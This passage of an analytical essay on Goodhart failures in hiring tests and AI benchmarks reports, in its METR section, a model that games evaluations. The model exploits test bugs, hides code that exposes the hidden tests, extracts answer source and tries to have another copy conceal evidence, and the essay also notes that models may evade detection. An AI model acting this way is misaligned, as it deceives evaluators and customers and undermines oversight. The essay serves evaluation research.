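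It is harder to get a second score with independent noise than just to get a second score. Suppose half the noise variance of 200 comes from luck and half from a knack for this format of test. Then for people who score 80, ability, knack and luck each contribute ten points on average, and these people average 70 when they take the same sort of test again. Coached applicants would also average 70, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that these people had been coached. A different kind of measurement, such as a day of trial work, would avoid this mistake if the knack doesn't help there.

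An evaluator can check for extremal failure by measuring the ability of people at different scores. If the test is noisier than expected, ability falls short of the prediction in proportion to the score's distance from the average, by 1.7 points at a score of 60 and 5 points at a score of 80. If the usual relationship between score and ability stops holding at 70, there is no shortfall below that score. If coaching raised the scores, the shortfall is five points at every score. The best-of-n experiments that scored the winners at several values of n made this kind of comparison.

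Examining the tail requires many applicants. With the spread of scores that the employer assumed, about 1.7% of applicants score 80 or more, so finding 25 of them takes about 1,500 applicants. Finding 25 who score 90 or more takes over 10,000. The average work of 25 hires has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect a shortfall of 5 points. Detecting the shortfall of 1.7 points at a score of 60 would take about 100 hires whom the employer would normally turn away. A decline in the tail does not prove that the relation changes there, since heavy-tailed luck also lowers the average work of the very highest scorers. A retest helps distinguish the two causes, because the scores of people who had enormous luck will fall much further than those of people who know the answers to irrelevant questions.

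To test for causal failure, the employer can toss a coin for each applicant and coach those who get heads. If coaching teaches only technique, the coached group averages 60 on the test and the other group 50, while both average 50 in ability. Among applicants who score exactly 80, average ability is 60 for those who were coached and 65 for the others. To learn each group's average ability, the employer has to try out people from both groups regardless of their scores, which few employers would want to do.

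Comparing people with equal scores is easier but can miss a problem. Suppose coaching adds ten points to an applicant's score and five to their ability. A coached applicant who scores 80 then has an expected ability of 65, the same as an uncoached applicant with that score, so the comparison finds no difference. It misses that half of the score gain reflects no gain in ability, because each extra point also predicts only half a point of ability among uncoached applicants. Comparing group averages would show that coaching raised scores by ten points and ability by five.

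A trial on a few cases can also miss what happens when a regulator acts on many. In the windmill example, a single trial turbine would yield only about 3% less than the wind measurements imply, so it would give little warning of the loss with 50 turbines.

To detect adversarial failure, the employer can compare applicants from before and after it announced the cut-off. If the average score rose from 50 to 60, and the job performance of people who score 80 fell from 65 to 60, the announcement is a plausible cause. But the job market may also have changed that year. If scores rose by four points at a branch that announced nothing, about six of the ten points are due to the announcement. Choosing at random which branches announce the rule would make this comparison much stronger.

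An evaluator who has no earlier records can still detect manipulation by using an undisclosed metric. Manheim suggests secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric afterwards as ways to prevent manipulation, and each can also help detect it. For example, an employer could prepare ten tasks and pick one at random on the day. Coached applicants would do well on the announced test but no better on the task than they would have without coaching. A low result on the hidden task could also mean that it is harder, so the employer needs to try it on people who had no reason to prepare. Manheim also warns that secrecy makes a system seem less fair and reduces trust.

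### What past data can show

Records are often enough to find regressional failure if someone measured the same cases twice. They can also reveal extremal failure, but only within the range of scores they cover. An employer with no staff who scored above 70 has no evidence about people who score that high.

Identifying causal failure usually takes an experiment, because the same records can fit opposite causal explanations. Sometimes an accident can serve as one. If a clerk once mistakenly added points to files at random, the employer can use those files to see what a score indicates when it has been changed from outside. Otherwise, the employer has to rely on what it knows about how coaching works. Adversarial failure shows up in the records only if people already knew the rule and had a reason to care about it.

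An offline test checks a rule against existing data. Suppose that 95% of the rules that applicants could game, and 95% of those they couldn't, would pass a check on last year's applicants. Passing then doesn't change the odds that a rule can be gamed. The check doesn't separate the two kinds of rule because nobody last year was responding to the rule being tested, just as nobody could respond to the newspaper's unpublished forecasts.

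Most AI benchmarks are also offline tests, although the model may act on a computer while taking them. They consist of fixed tasks that a program can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Scores on self-contained tasks don't show how well a model handles these conditions.

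One way to check is to measure the goal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is direct evidence about the top-ranked models, but it doesn't identify a kind of failure, because the best model on the index could still be the best at the work, and leading the index doesn't imply that a model can match an employee.

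Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and widening. Naam says that between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to score them, which would make benchmarks a poor proxy from the start. The gap would be a Goodhart effect only if optimising for benchmarks had made the proxy worse. Growth that falls further behind the forecasts doesn't establish this, because the forecasts may have been too steep.

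### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from August 2024 to compare models. Each comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests that it cannot see. The proxy is the share of problems passed, and the goal is skill at software engineering.

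OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

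The engineers provided the independent second measurement needed to test for regressional failure. Running the models again would not have helped, because a faulty test rejects the same correct answer every time. OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the engineers' figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited.

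If those 82 problems were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. That would leave little to gain from the fair problems, so a model whose score kept rising would have to pass more and more of the faulty ones. This would be an extremal failure, in which an extra point reflects less engineering skill near the top of the scale than lower down. The audit makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because nobody measured engineering skill separately at each score level.

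OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Older models may also have solved some of them, so one can't simply subtract the 6.2 points from that rise.

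A model trained on a benchmark's answers can remember them and score higher without being more skilled. This is causal failure if the regulator is a company that uses the benchmark to track its own progress. It is adversarial failure if the regulator is a customer comparing companies, and a company trained on the answers to win the comparison. The audit gives no evidence of that motive. The projects are public, and many companies train on public code for general reasons.

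The size of the effect is also uncertain. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen. But a well-known problem might be both easier to remember and easier to solve. A developer could settle this by training two otherwise identical models, one with a random half of the answers and one without, and comparing their results on that half. The audit didn't include this experiment, so although it provides evidence of faulty measurement and of exposure to the answers, it doesn't show how much of any model's score came from either.

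OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of remembered answers, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. One review, done mainly by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken problems, and another by a group of engineers found 249. These counts are not fully independent, because both reviews covered only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged and would therefore omit any fault the filter missed.

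Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of the problems, or about 69, the main fault was tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the public problems, or about 587. By the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken problems. Even if all 69 problems with tests that check too little are among these, about 36 passes remain. A model could have passed those by guessing what a faulty test required or by remembering it, and the audit doesn't show which.

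### Three readings of one time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

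| How the estimate treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those six tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator caught all the cheating, the model would have solved between two and eight tasks had it been unable to cheat, so its honest success rate lies between 20% and 80%. The 50% is right only if the model would have solved half of the six, as it did with the other four. That is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it.

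By the same reasoning, 11.3 hours is probably too low an estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do honestly, and 270 hours is too high. The most useful reading depends on the goal. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that tricks the tests, so it makes sense for them to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do to a computer system would count a successful exploit as an ability, although the time horizon was not designed to measure it.

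The published evidence supports a diagnosis of adversarial failure. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Neither bad luck nor an unfamiliar range of tasks would explain these actions on the test environment. The evidence is weaker on what prompted the cheating. METR believes the instructions and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, but its June summary includes no comparison between models that knew how they would be scored and models that didn't.

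The measurement is also noisy. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. Lee reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also had a wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Choosing the model with the longest measured horizon therefore partly selects for luck.

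METR considers none of its three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The benchmark results serve as a second measurement, but OpenAI supplied them, and they would share the same error if the model also cheated on those benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

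METR would worry if a future model showed much less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. The usual test for adversarial failure compares behaviour under different conditions, and it doesn't work if the agent can tell which condition it is in. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether a model is misbehaving less or has become better at hiding it.

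Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence from METR's tests of public models and say in their title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR revised its methods in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks should help with the shortage of data at the top of the scale, and a human judge is harder to fool with a hidden exploit than an automatic test. But an evaluator who catches a model cheating on a long task still has to decide how to count that attempt.
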